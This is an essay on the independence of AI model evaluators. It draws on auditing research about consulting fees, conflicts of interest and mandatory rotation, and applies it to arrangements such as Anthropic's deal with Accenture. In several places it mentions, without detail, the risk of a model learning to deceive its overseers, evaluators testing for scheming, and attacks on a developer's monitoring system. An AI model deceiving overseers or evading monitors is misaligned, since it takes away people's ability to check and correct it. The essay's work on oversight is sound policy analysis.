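Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew reexamined the finding a year later in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). They objected mainly to the accruals measure. Frankel and his colleagues had ignored whether unexplained accruals were positive or negative, so a company with unexplained accruals of +4% of its assets got the same score as one with −4%, even though the first had overstated its profit and the second had understated it. Companies doing unusually well or badly also tend to have large unexplained accruals, and they may buy more consulting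 for ordinary business reasons.

Ashbaugh and her colleagues adjusted the measure for each company's performance and separated accruals that raised profit from those that lowered it. Companies that bought more services did not have larger profit-raising accruals, the kind a compromised auditor would be expected to allow. The researchers also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. These results greatly weaken the case for harm but don't rule it out, because a lenient auditor might also let a company lower its profit this year with an excessive charge, then reverse the charge in a bad year.

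DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to issue going-concern opinions, which publicly warn that a client may not survive. They found no significant link, even when they allowed for the possibility that fees and warnings influence each other. They attributed this to auditors fearing lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they value the extra fees.

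Lawsuits don't seem to be the only thing restraining auditors. Research on private companies in Norway, where auditors face much less risk of being sued, also found no evidence that high fees made auditors less willing to issue warnings. This matters for AI evaluation because investors sue auditors, but nobody has yet sued an evaluator for missing a dangerous model. If lawsuits were the main restraint, the result would offer little reassurance about AI evaluators.

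Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, asked which services did harm. They compared companies that had to correct their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not.

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | US law from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Design of financial information systems | No significant increase | Banned |
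| Internal audit | No significant increase | Banned |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements | Allowed with approval |
| Unspecified other services | Some increase | Depends on the service |

Congress thus banned two services for which this study found no sign of harm. It allowed tax services, which is consistent with both this study and Gleason and Mills's work on tax reserves, though in both cases the companies that bought tax services may simply have been more careful. The most troubling category, "unspecified", is also the least informative because it could include almost anything.

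### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure an auditor's dependence on a client. Frankel and his colleagues relied mainly on the share of a client's fees that went to services other than the audit. Suppose Company A pays its auditor $100,000 for the audit and $300,000 for consulting, while Company B pays $20 million for the audit and $10 million for consulting. By this measure A's auditor is more compromised, at 75% against 33%, but B's auditor has far more to lose by upsetting its client. Ghosh et al. (2009) point out that, in economic theory, the temptation to please a client depends on how much of the auditor's total revenue comes from that client, not on the mix of fees.

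That measure doesn't clearly show harm either. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), by Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis, looked at how important clients were to the local office that audited them, which is closer to the Enron audit partner's position. Auditors treated their larger clients more strictly, probably because a scandal at a large client would do more damage.

Averages can also hide a problem that affects only a few auditors. David Larcker and Scott Richardson studied more than 5,000 company-years from 2000 and 2001, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Companies that spent a larger share of their auditor fees on non-audit services had larger accruals on average, but the pattern came from about 8.5% of the sample, mostly smaller companies with weaker governance. Among companies generally, higher total fees went with smaller accruals. A regulator might reasonably ban a service that corrupts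 one auditor in twelve, but a study of averages could easily miss the problem or mistake it for a general one.

The timing of the fees may matter more than any of this. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, argued that researchers had been studying fees from the wrong year, because an auditor that already sells a client a lot of consulting may have little more to gain, while one that sells it little can hope to sell more. They therefore studied clients that bought few non-audit services in the year of the audit and more the next year. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when audit partners were under pressure to sell, these clients' audits were worse.

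This would explain why earlier studies found so little. If an auditor is lenient in 2000 and wins the consulting contract in 2001, comparing fees and accounts for 2000 will show a lenient auditor with hardly any consulting income. But future purchases are only a proxy for what the auditor hoped to sell. A company about to restructure may have messier accounts this year and buy more advice next year even if its auditor isn't lenient. Causholli and colleagues suggested that regulators consider the whole relationship between auditor and client, and how audit firms pay their partners, not just one year's fees.

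Better measures of audit quality might settle some of these disputes. In *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) used internal assessments of auditors' work instead of inferring its quality from clients' accounts. They found no link, on average, between audit quality and fees for non-audit services. For private clients, though, audit quality seems to fall as those fees rise, according to the University of Kentucky, where Causholli taught.

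On the best reading of this research, consulting fees didn't corrupt most auditors but probably did affect some, especially when few other people were watching the accounts or the auditors might win a big contract. AI evaluators are in a fairly similar position, because outsiders can seldom check their conclusions and the market for their services is growing fast.

### When investors stop believing the auditor

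The evidence on independence in appearance is more consistent. In *A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (2014), Mark DeFond and Jieying Zhang noted that studies of what investors and lenders think tend to find harm from nonaudit services, while studies of the accounts themselves mostly don't. In an earlier review, *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, Jere Francis saw "no smoking gun evidence" tying these services to audit failures, but found that they could damage the appearance of independence and were associated with lower share prices.

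Frankel and his colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind in 2001. On the day companies disclosed their audit fees, the shares of those that had paid their auditors more for other services than investors would have expected tended to do worse. They called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a poor audit.

Investors may have been wrong about the risk, but even a mistaken belief makes an honest audit less useful. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that an AI model has a serious problem, and that an evaluator would detect it 70% of the time. If they are sure the evaluator would report it, a clean report lowers their estimate to about 7%. If the evaluator's consulting contract makes them think it would keep quiet about 30% of the problems it found, the same report lowers their estimate only to about 11%, even if the evaluator is honest.

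Disclosure helps readers adjust their trust in an AI evaluation, but they can't learn from it how much to adjust. No number combines many people's judgments of how far to trust an evaluation, the way a share price combines investors' guesses about a company's value.

### The American and European bans

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it unlawful for an accounting firm to audit a US public company while also providing it with any of these services:

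- bookkeeping
- design and implementation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions (judgements on whether the price of a deal is fair)
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management functions and human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The accounting regulator that the Act created can ban additional services. The auditor may provide any service that isn't banned, including most tax services, if the client's audit committee, a group of its independent directors, approves it in advance. The regulator later banned auditors from selling their clients aggressive tax schemes.

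Most of the list follows from the principles that auditors should not check their own work and should not act as the client's managers or advocates. An auditor that kept the client's books would be checking its own entries, and one that argued the client's case in court would find it hard to question the client's claims during an audit.

The EU's Regulation 537/2014 took effect in June 2016 for banks, insurers and listed companies. Its list of banned services is longer and includes payroll, work on financing and investment strategy, and most tax services. Member states may allow some tax and valuation work if any effect on the accounts is immaterial. The ban on designing internal control systems for financial information also covers the year before the audited period, because an auditor could otherwise finish building a system in December and begin auditing it in January.

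The EU also caps what auditors can earn from the services it allows. Once an auditor has provided such services to a client for three consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the client's average audit fee over those years. If a client paid €1 million, €1.1 million and €1.2 million for its last three audits, it could buy at most €770,000 of other services from its auditor in the fourth year. If Enron's audit fees had held steady at $25 million, the same rule would have limited its auditor's other permitted work to $17.5 million.

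Under a separate EU rule, an auditor that has earned more than 15% of its total fees from one client in each of three years must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. This measure of dependence on a client is much closer to what matters in economic theory.

### What the bans changed

US companies bought far less from their auditors after 2002, and some of the big accounting firms sold or spun off their consulting businesses around that time. They later built new ones, which mostly serve companies they don't audit. It's harder to tell whether audits improved because of the ban. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator that inspects audit firms and made chief executives certify their accounts, and every auditor had just watched Andersen collapse. Any of these could explain an improvement. The EU introduced its service rules together with mandatory rotation of audit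 firms, so the effects of the two are also hard to separate.

The difference Bell and his colleagues found between public and private clients is at least consistent with the US ban having a benefit, since the ban applies only to audits of public companies. But public companies also have stronger boards and more shareholders watching, so the comparison can't isolate the ban's effect.

A ban may also leave some clients with worse auditors. In *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services*, Friedman and Mahieux (2021) used a mathematical model to study how firms compete when the clients that want more auditing also want more consulting. In the model, a ban leads firms to invest more in audit quality, but average quality can still fall because some clients may move to a weaker auditor. For example, a company that mainly wants a good firm's advice may keep that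 firm as a consultant and hire a worse one for the audit.

Because good AI evaluators are scarce, barring them from paid work for the developers they evaluate risks making evaluations worse. If Apollo had to choose between advising OpenAI on scheming and judging OpenAI's safeguards against it, OpenAI might prefer to have Apollo as an adviser. An independent but less capable group would then do the evaluation.

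### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced the agreement with Accenture on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay promising embedded evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies also plan to work with other evaluators and AI developers.

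Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for paying for independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, but said that pooled or government money would be better and that neither was yet available. Anthropic also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so direct payment would not by itself put Accenture outside normal auditing practice. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron was also a small client for Andersen, and it was very important to the people who worked on its account. Faculty is a small part of Accenture, and Faculty's managers could well see Anthropic as the client their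 business depends on.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the greater concern. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. According to TechInformed, Accenture also agreed to give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Anthropic called its largest deployment.

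Accenture is therefore a large customer of the company it evaluates. It also sells clients help with using Claude, and they might buy less of that help if Accenture found Claude unsafe. This income wouldn't appear in a list of payments from Anthropic, because it comes from those clients.

US rules bar auditors from having this kind of tie to the companies they audit. In 2004, an SEC administrative judge found that Ernst & Young had broken independence rules by auditing the software company PeopleSoft while doing joint business with it. The firm's consultants installed PeopleSoft's software for other companies, much as Accenture's consultants now help companies use Claude. The judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new public companies as audit clients for six months.

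There are arguments in Accenture's favour. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so clients who lost confidence in Claude might still hire Accenture to install something else. Its knowledge of how companies use AI could help it find problems that a research nonprofit would miss. It would also lose many customers if it hid a fault in a product it had told them to use.

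These arguments work best for ordinary faults, such as a model that leaks data or makes costly mistakes, because Accenture's customers would notice them. They work poorly for the risk that a model is learning to deceive its overseers, because customers might see nothing wrong for years and the evaluator's verdict could be the main evidence. Being paid by several developers doesn't help much either, since they all want customers to believe that AI is safe to adopt.

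Accenture as a whole could easily pass Anthropic's test of financial independence for evaluators, which suggests the test is too narrow. It should also cover money an evaluator earns by selling the developer's products to third parties, and apply to the team doing the evaluation as well as its parent company.

The same conflict could affect the external auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord. Large accounting firms are clearly qualified for that work, but they also sell AI services. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology, execute deals* (2026) announced an expanded alliance under which PwC, one of the four largest audit firms, uses Claude in its work for clients across many industries. If PwC then audited Anthropic's safety commitments, its own business would depend partly on Anthropic's product.

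### Goodfire and a rival's investment

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses this case to criticise AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent.

AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, financially or organisationally. It has no equivalent rule for the developer's competitors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it to comply with the standard, but the stake would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

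A competitor's stake creates a different bias from the one at Accenture. Anthropic would gain if customers came to think OpenAI's models were less safe, so Goodfire might be too harsh on them to please its investor, or too lenient to win more work from OpenAI. These biases may not cancel out, because Goodfire might care much more about one relationship than the other. But most minority investors have little say in a company's daily work, so without evidence of control, the stake is mainly a problem of appearance.

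Goodfire's tie to Anthropic is arguably a greater risk to OpenAI than to the public, because Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models and a careless conversation could pass something useful to a rival. OpenAI could have chosen another company if it thought the risk was serious. Goodfire's work is also mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, so the tie matters less than it would if the public were relying on Goodfire's assessment.

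Medicine has a proportionate rule for such cases. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to competitors as relevant when their panels write treatment guidelines. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, Goodfire could explain what it found inside a model while an organisation with no stake in either company decides whether the model is safe.

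### Which services an evaluator should be free to sell

Few AI evaluators yet depend on selling other services to developers, so a ban would be easier now than it was in accounting, where regulators acted after nearly every large audit client was already buying other services from its auditor. The list of banned services in section 201 was written for financial audits, but the reasoning behind it also applies to most of the services an AI evaluator might sell.

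| Work for the developer | Nearest parallel in auditing | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards or monitors that the evaluator will test | Designing financial systems | Ban |
| Writing a risk report that the evaluator will review | Bookkeeping | Ban |
| Running the developer's own safety testing | Internal audit | Ban |
| Selling or installing the developer's models | Joint business with a client | Ban |
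| Lobbying for the developer | Advocacy | Ban |
| Testing an unrelated product | Other assurance work | Allow, with fees disclosed |
| Courses or test software sold to everyone on the same terms | Minor unrelated services | Allow, within an income limit |
| Attacking safeguards and explaining the faults | Advice on internal controls | Allow, with conditions |
| Specialised research, such as interpretability | Tax services | Allow, with conditions |

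The services proposed for a ban would either make evaluators judge their own work or give them a stake in the developer's success. Banning them would lose little expertise, because developers can write their own risk reports and hire any consulting firm to install their models. Kinney and his colleagues found no harm from two of the parallel services in accounting, so the case for a ban rests partly on appearance. But with so few published AI evaluations, any harm would be much harder to notice than in accounting.

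Services in the middle group do less to compromise an evaluator, but enough income from any service can make an evaluator dependent on the developer. The EU's 70% cap would work badly because it is tied to the audit fee. METR charges developers nothing for its evaluations, so the cap would bar it from selling them any of these services. An evaluator that does charge could raise its evaluation fee to be allowed to sell more consulting. A limit based on the evaluator's total income makes more sense. Under a 15% limit, for example, an evaluator with an income of $20 million could earn at most $3 million from any one developer. In the EU, passing 15% only triggers a discussion, but an evaluator that relies on four or five developers may need a firmer rule.

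A ban would harm the last group most. Only a handful of organisations can find hidden deception or study a model's internals well, and developers need their help before something goes wrong. A rule for this work could let evaluators diagnose problems but not fix them. US auditors can point out weaknesses in a client's financial controls, but can't build the new controls. An evaluator could likewise tell Anthropic that a monitor misses a certain attack and explain why, then leave Anthropic's engineers to fix it. The evaluator would still know a great deal about the monitor when it tested the new version.

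Sometimes the evaluator's specialists are the only people who can design the repair. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could form consortia or hire subcontractors when one organisation lacks the expertise. A specialist group that had worked for the developer could then supply technical evidence to a lead evaluator that had not done so, which would write the conclusion. This costs more, and the lead evaluator must know enough to recognise when its subcontractor is making excuses.

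The length of a ban matters as much as the list of services it covers. Section 201 applies while the firm is auditing the company, which works because auditors usually keep a client for years. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks. A six-week ban would let an evaluator publish a favorable report in January and sign a consulting contract in February. Causholli and her colleagues' findings suggest that the harm comes from the prospect of such a contract. An AI rule should therefore cover a year or two after the evaluation, and at least a year before it for any work the evaluator would later have to judge.

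## Repeat engagements and mandatory rotation

An evaluator can grow too close to a developer by reviewing its work repeatedly, even if it sells the developer nothing. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, in about thirteen months. By the fifth, its reviewers presumably had a good idea of which measurements to trust and whom to ask about the rest, but they may also have begun to accept some of the company's explanations without question.

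An auditor's tenure is the number of consecutive years it has served a client. Learning about the client should make the auditor more likely to detect a problem. But familiarity should make it less likely to report what it finds, and perhaps less likely to find problems at all, since people stop checking things that have always been fine. Auditors probably learn fastest at first, while trust builds slowly. If so, audits should improve for some years and then get worse. Mandatory rotation, a rule that forces clients to change auditors, works best if it replaces auditors after they have done most of their learning and before they become too trusting.

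### Long service and bad audits

Early research found most problems with audit quality at the start of the relationship. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies in their second or third year with an audit firm had lower-quality accounts than companies in years four to eight. Accounts were no worse at companies that had kept the same firm for nine years or more than at those in years four to eight.

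In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years with an auditor, and found no evidence that it was more likely after long tenure. They considered this consistent with the argument that mandatory rotation could make audits worse.

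But companies choose when to change auditors, which makes both results hard to interpret. A company that plans to inflate its profits may first get rid of a strict auditor. The fraud then falls in the new auditor's early years, however alert the new auditor is. Young companies also can't have had an auditor for long, and they may be riskier for other reasons. The early years of an audit relationship do seem to be risky, but forcing a company to replace an auditor it would have kept may not create the same risk.

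Both studies also measured how long a company kept the same audit firm, not the same lead partner. US audit firms already had to replace the lead partner after seven years at most, so a company in its ninth year with a firm had normally dealt with at least two. The firm's files and staff preserved its knowledge of the company, but the personal relationships changed. The finding of no decline after nine years is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the same person stays.

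Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, could study the effect of long tenure directly because they had Australian data from a time when partners did not have to rotate. The clearest decline was in going-concern opinions, the measure closest to an auditor's willingness to report bad news. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to issue one. Carey and Simnett also found some evidence that these partners' clients more often narrowly beat profit targets, but no link between long tenure and unusual accruals.

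Manry, Mock and Turner (2008), in *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?*, found the opposite in the United States. Partners with more than seven years at a small client seemed to accept less aggressive accounting, and tenure made no difference at large clients. But the study had only 90 observations, from private data, and relied on accruals, the measure on which Carey and Simnett had found no effect. Carey and Simnett's Australian result deserves more weight, though it comes from one country.

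### Factory inspectors who go back

Inspections of clothing and toy factories are a cleaner test of the effect of familiarity. Many Western brands require their suppliers to meet standards on wages, safety and child labour, and hire inspection companies to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections that one such company made of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 per inspection instead of the average 6.5.

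The inspection company told the researchers that it assigned inspectors by language, availability and whether the team had a qualified leader, so factories had little chance to pick a friendly inspector the way a company might pick a friendly auditor. The researchers also compared each factory with itself and adjusted for the number of earlier inspections. The result would mean little without that adjustment, because factories fix problems that inspectors point out. A factory's second inspection found nearly one violation fewer than its first, whoever carried it out.

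Returning inspectors may have missed the same violations they missed last time, or they may have seen the violations and let them pass. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its count gives equal weight to a badly marked aisle and a blocked fire exit.

Inspectors with more experience or training reported more violations, although each extra year of experience helped less. Each additional training course taken by the best-trained member of a team was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. Inspectors thus got better at inspecting in general, but knowing a particular factory didn't help them on balance. A factory is much easier to understand than a bank or an AI company, so knowledge of the site may be more useful to an AI evaluator. The effect of having inspected the same factory before was also modest. It was half the size of the 8% drop in reported violations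 when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the inspection.

### What the law requires

US rules limit how long individuals, but not firms, can audit the same client. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five consecutive years, then stay off that client's audit for five more. Earlier professional rules let lead partners stay for up to seven years and return after two. The current rules exempt audit firms with fewer than five public clients and fewer than ten partners if the audit regulator reviews the affected audits at least once every three years.

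The 2002 Act also ordered a study of requiring companies to rotate audit firms, and the resulting 2003 government report gave the idea little support. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), raised it again in 2011. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

In the EU, by contrast, Regulation 537/2014 limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, bank or insurer, and the firm must then wait four years before returning. Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or up to 24 if it appoints more than one firm to audit it jointly. In exceptional cases, a regulator can grant another two years. The lead partners must change after seven years at most and wait three before returning. *Auditor Changes and Audit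 Fees in Italy* (McKeon, 2019) reports that Italy allows audit firms nine years.

### When a new partner takes over

Mandatory rotation removes auditors whom the client would have kept, so it gives researchers a better test than voluntary changes do. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied it in China using records of audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments are an unusually direct measure of audit quality because each one means that the auditor both found an error and acted on it.

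Audit adjustments became more common in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The increase in the first year may occur because a new partner notices problems the old one had stopped seeing. Rotation may also improve the audit before the old partner leaves, because someone who knows a colleague will soon review the files has a reason to fix problems first.

The benefit varied even within China. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found that audits of 273 listed Chinese companies improved in the three years after a change of partner. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. There was no improvement where a handful of large firms dominated or legal institutions were stronger. AI evaluation has few binding rules, which on this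 evidence makes a benefit from rotation more likely, but the very small number of evaluators makes one less likely.

Rotating audit partners had little effect on audit quality in the US. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit. Audits got neither better nor worse over a partner's term, as measured by accruals, going-concern opinions, fraud scores and inspectors' findings. The accruals test was precise enough to detect a yearly change of less than 0.1% of a company's assets.

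One measure did change, as clients announced more corrections of earlier accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived. This suggests that new partners catch some of their predecessors' mistakes. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the version of the study published in 2021, likewise reported little support for a benefit from a new partner's fresh perspective.

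Changing partners also had little effect on audit hours or fees. Total hours were about 2% higher in a partner's first year than in the third, and fees were about 1% lower. Part of the reason is shadowing, in which the next partner starts following the audit before taking over. At large clients, partners as a group worked more hours in the final year of a lead partner's term, while the lead partner's own hours were about 16% lower than in the third year. The new lead partner then needed no extra time in the first year. At small clients, where there was no sign of shadowing, the new partner worked about 6% more.

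This doesn't prove that tenure is harmless, because no partner in the US data could stay beyond five years, and the decline Carey and Simnett found appeared after seven. The two results are consistent if five years is short enough to prevent the problem. Gipper and colleagues caution that their results don't show that five years is the right limit, and that a longer one might have worked just as well.

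The length of the break matters too. Chinese audit partners could return to a client after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* (Firth, Rui and Wu, 2012) found that those who did tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just imposed large adjustments on them. If the client has any say in who returns, a short break may let it escape a strict auditor.

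### When a new firm takes over

Replacing the whole audit firm costs much more than replacing a partner. Italy has required it since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, so they earned about 28% less per hour (0.84 ÷ 1.17 = 0.72). They more than recovered the discount through higher fees later, and outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year.

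Italian companies got worse audits at first for this money. The quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years after a company changed audit firms than later in the new firm's tenure. The outgoing firms did not reduce their effort, so the drop in quality came from the incoming firms.

Another Italian study suggests a different reason why audits improved with time. Audit firms in Italy served three-year terms, renewable twice, so they could not be reappointed after the third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2014), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounting in that final term. They may have known the client best by then, or they may have stopped worrying about keeping it. If they were still learning about the client in year seven, nine years may be too short. But if they became stricter because they could no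 longer be reappointed, a single non-renewable term would make them strict from the start.

Italy added compulsory partner changes in 2006, which let researchers compare them with compulsory firm changes. Pettinicchio (2020) reports in *Empirical evidence*, a summary of research with Jo Horton and Gilad Livne, that changing the partner improved audits and that changing the firm brought no further improvement. She warns that partner changes may have worked so well only because the firms also knew they would eventually have to leave.

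South Korea required large numbers of companies to change audit firms between 2006 and 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found no significant change in quality, measured by unusual accruals. Fees for audits after a mandatory change were higher than before the rule, but lower than continuing clients paid. Audit hours and fees also rose at companies that had not changed firms. This may mean that the prospect of a successor made every auditor more careful, or that something else raised both in those years.

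| Change | Hours in the first year | Fees in the first year | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lead partner | 2% higher | 1% lower | Little change |
| US audit firm | 9% higher | 15% lower | More faults found by inspectors at first |
| Italian audit firm | 17% higher | 16% lower | Lower for three years |
| South Korean audit firm | Higher than before the rule | Higher than before the rule | No significant change |

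The second row comes from 431 changes of audit firm in Gipper and colleagues' data that no rule required. In the new firm's first year, PCAOB inspectors were about 14 percentage points more likely to find a serious fault in the audit. The overall rate among inspected audits was 34%. Companies often change firms because something is wrong, so the new firms may have taken on harder audits.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) also concluded that the Korean policy had not achieved its aim, and that longer tenure generally went with better audits. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) reviewed several countries' experience and found that nobody had shown that the benefits of changing firms outweighed the costs. An institute belonging to EY, a large audit firm with an interest in keeping its clients,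 published that review, and overlapping teams produced much of the Italian evidence. Still, the case for making firms rotate is weak, and somewhat weaker than the case for changing the people in charge of the audit.

### How many evaluators could take over

Rotation is only possible if another evaluator is available to take over. Even in accounting, companies can have few firms to choose from. McKeon reports that 11 of 100 large and mid-sized Italian companies changed auditors between 2016 and 2017, and that PwC gained six clients in the process.

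In AI evaluation, the number of experienced evaluators depends on the test. Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have all looked for signs of deceptive behaviour in frontier models. For other work, the 2026 announcements name only one or two organisations. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tested its monitoring system by attacking it. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face as a single team. Goodfire is the only specialist in model internals among the four groups embedded at OpenAI. Other organisations could probably learn to do this work, but few have done it inside a frontier developer.

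Independence rules would shrink the pool further. Suppose OpenAI needs an outside judgement on whether its training encourages scheming. A rule against self-review might exclude Apollo, which helped develop a training method to reduce scheming. If METR had also reached its term limit, only the AI Security Institute would be left of the three. As a government body with other duties, it may not want to become the default evaluator for an American company. If a rotation rule leaves a developer with one possible evaluator, that evaluator has no competition, and the public has no alternative if the evaluator does poor work.

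### What a newcomer would have to relearn

Nobody has measured how long a new evaluator takes to become familiar with an AI developer, but the audit figures allow a rough estimate. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If a new evaluator needed 17% more time, as Italian audit firms did, the same assessment would take nearly five more person-weeks.

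That figure is probably too low for AI evaluators. An accountant who moves to a new client finds books kept under familiar standards, whereas each AI developer has built its own training systems, monitors and internal tests. If newcomers needed 50% more time, the same team would need about five and a half more weeks. A six-week visit like Transluce's can't easily be extended, and a newcomer might spend two or three of those weeks getting started, so frequent rotation works badly when visits are short.

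However, some of an evaluator's knowledge would have become outdated anyway. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. At two major models a year, a five-year term would cover about ten models. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts its models and the software around them. An evaluator who has been away for a year has missed a lot, but one who stayed would also have had to learn how the newest model behaves.

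Other knowledge lasts longer, such as where a company keeps its logs, how staff handle alerts and which of them answer questions candidly. A newcomer can get some of this from a good handover. Evaluators learn the rest by spending time with staff, and they also form friendships that way.

Calendar years are a poor measure of time spent with a client. The median lead partner in Gipper and colleagues' data spent 293 hours a year on a client, or about 1,465 hours over a five-year term. An embedded evaluator working 40 hours a week would pass that total in 37 weeks. A five-year limit copied from auditing would therefore let the evaluator spend about seven times as many hours with the developer as the partner spends with the client. Hours aren't a perfect measure either, since US rules put no limit on junior auditors, who may spend far longer with a client than the partner does. Still, judging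 by hours, one or two years inside a developer seems a more sensible limit for the lead evaluator.

### Changing the organisation, the people or neither

Replacing the whole evaluation organisation removes the most bias, because the new evaluator has no earlier conclusions to defend and the old one can't gain future access by being lenient in its last year. This option also costs the most and requires the most evaluators. An audit firm that gives up one client can maintain its skills by working for hundreds of others. An evaluator that had to leave Anthropic would lose one of the few places where it can study the most advanced models, and in four years away it would miss several generations of them.

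Changing the lead staff is much easier, and evaluators could start now. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website. With six people at Anthropic, it could replace the leader every year or two and have the successor shadow the last few months. But the new leader would still work for the same managers and depend on the same access. They may also find it awkward to contradict their predecessor in a group of 25, where the two might share an office. When US audit firms changed the lead and reviewing partners together, clients were a little more likely to announce corrections, and auditors were a little more likely to report weak financial controls. An evaluator could also replace the leader and the internal reviewer at the same time, though the handover would be slightly rougher.

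Very small evaluators couldn't rotate leaders, because they have only one person who can lead a given kind of test. Following the model of the US exemption for small audit firms, they could keep the same leader if another organisation regularly reviewed their work.

A developer could also have two evaluators at once, with terms that end at different times. Suppose an evaluator finds 50% of serious problems in its first year with a developer and 70% in its second. A developer with one evaluator, replaced every two years, would average 60%. Two evaluators who search independently, with terms staggered so that one is always in its first year and the other in its second, would together find 85% every year (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). If both were replaced at the same time, they would find 75% in the first year and 91% in the second, for an average of 83%. Most of the gain comes from having a second evaluator.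 Staggering the terms adds only two percentage points to the average, but it avoids the drop to 75% after every change.

In practice, the gain would be smaller, because two evaluators with similar methods miss some of the same things. Each may also be less careful if it assumes the other is checking. They should write down their conclusions separately before comparing them. The developer would have to spend more staff time answering questions and share its secrets with more people. The EU's 24-year limit for joint audits also suggests that a company with more than one auditor can safely keep them for longer.

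### A schedule for three evaluators and four developers

Three evaluators, A, B and C, could cover Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in this way. Each developer has two evaluators at a time. An evaluator stays with a developer for two years, then spends one year away from it. Each cell lists the evaluator in its second year before the newcomer.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
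| Anthropic | A, B | B, C | C, A |
| Google | B, C | C, A | A, B |
| Meta | C, A | A, B | B, C |
| OpenAI | A, B | B, C | C, A |

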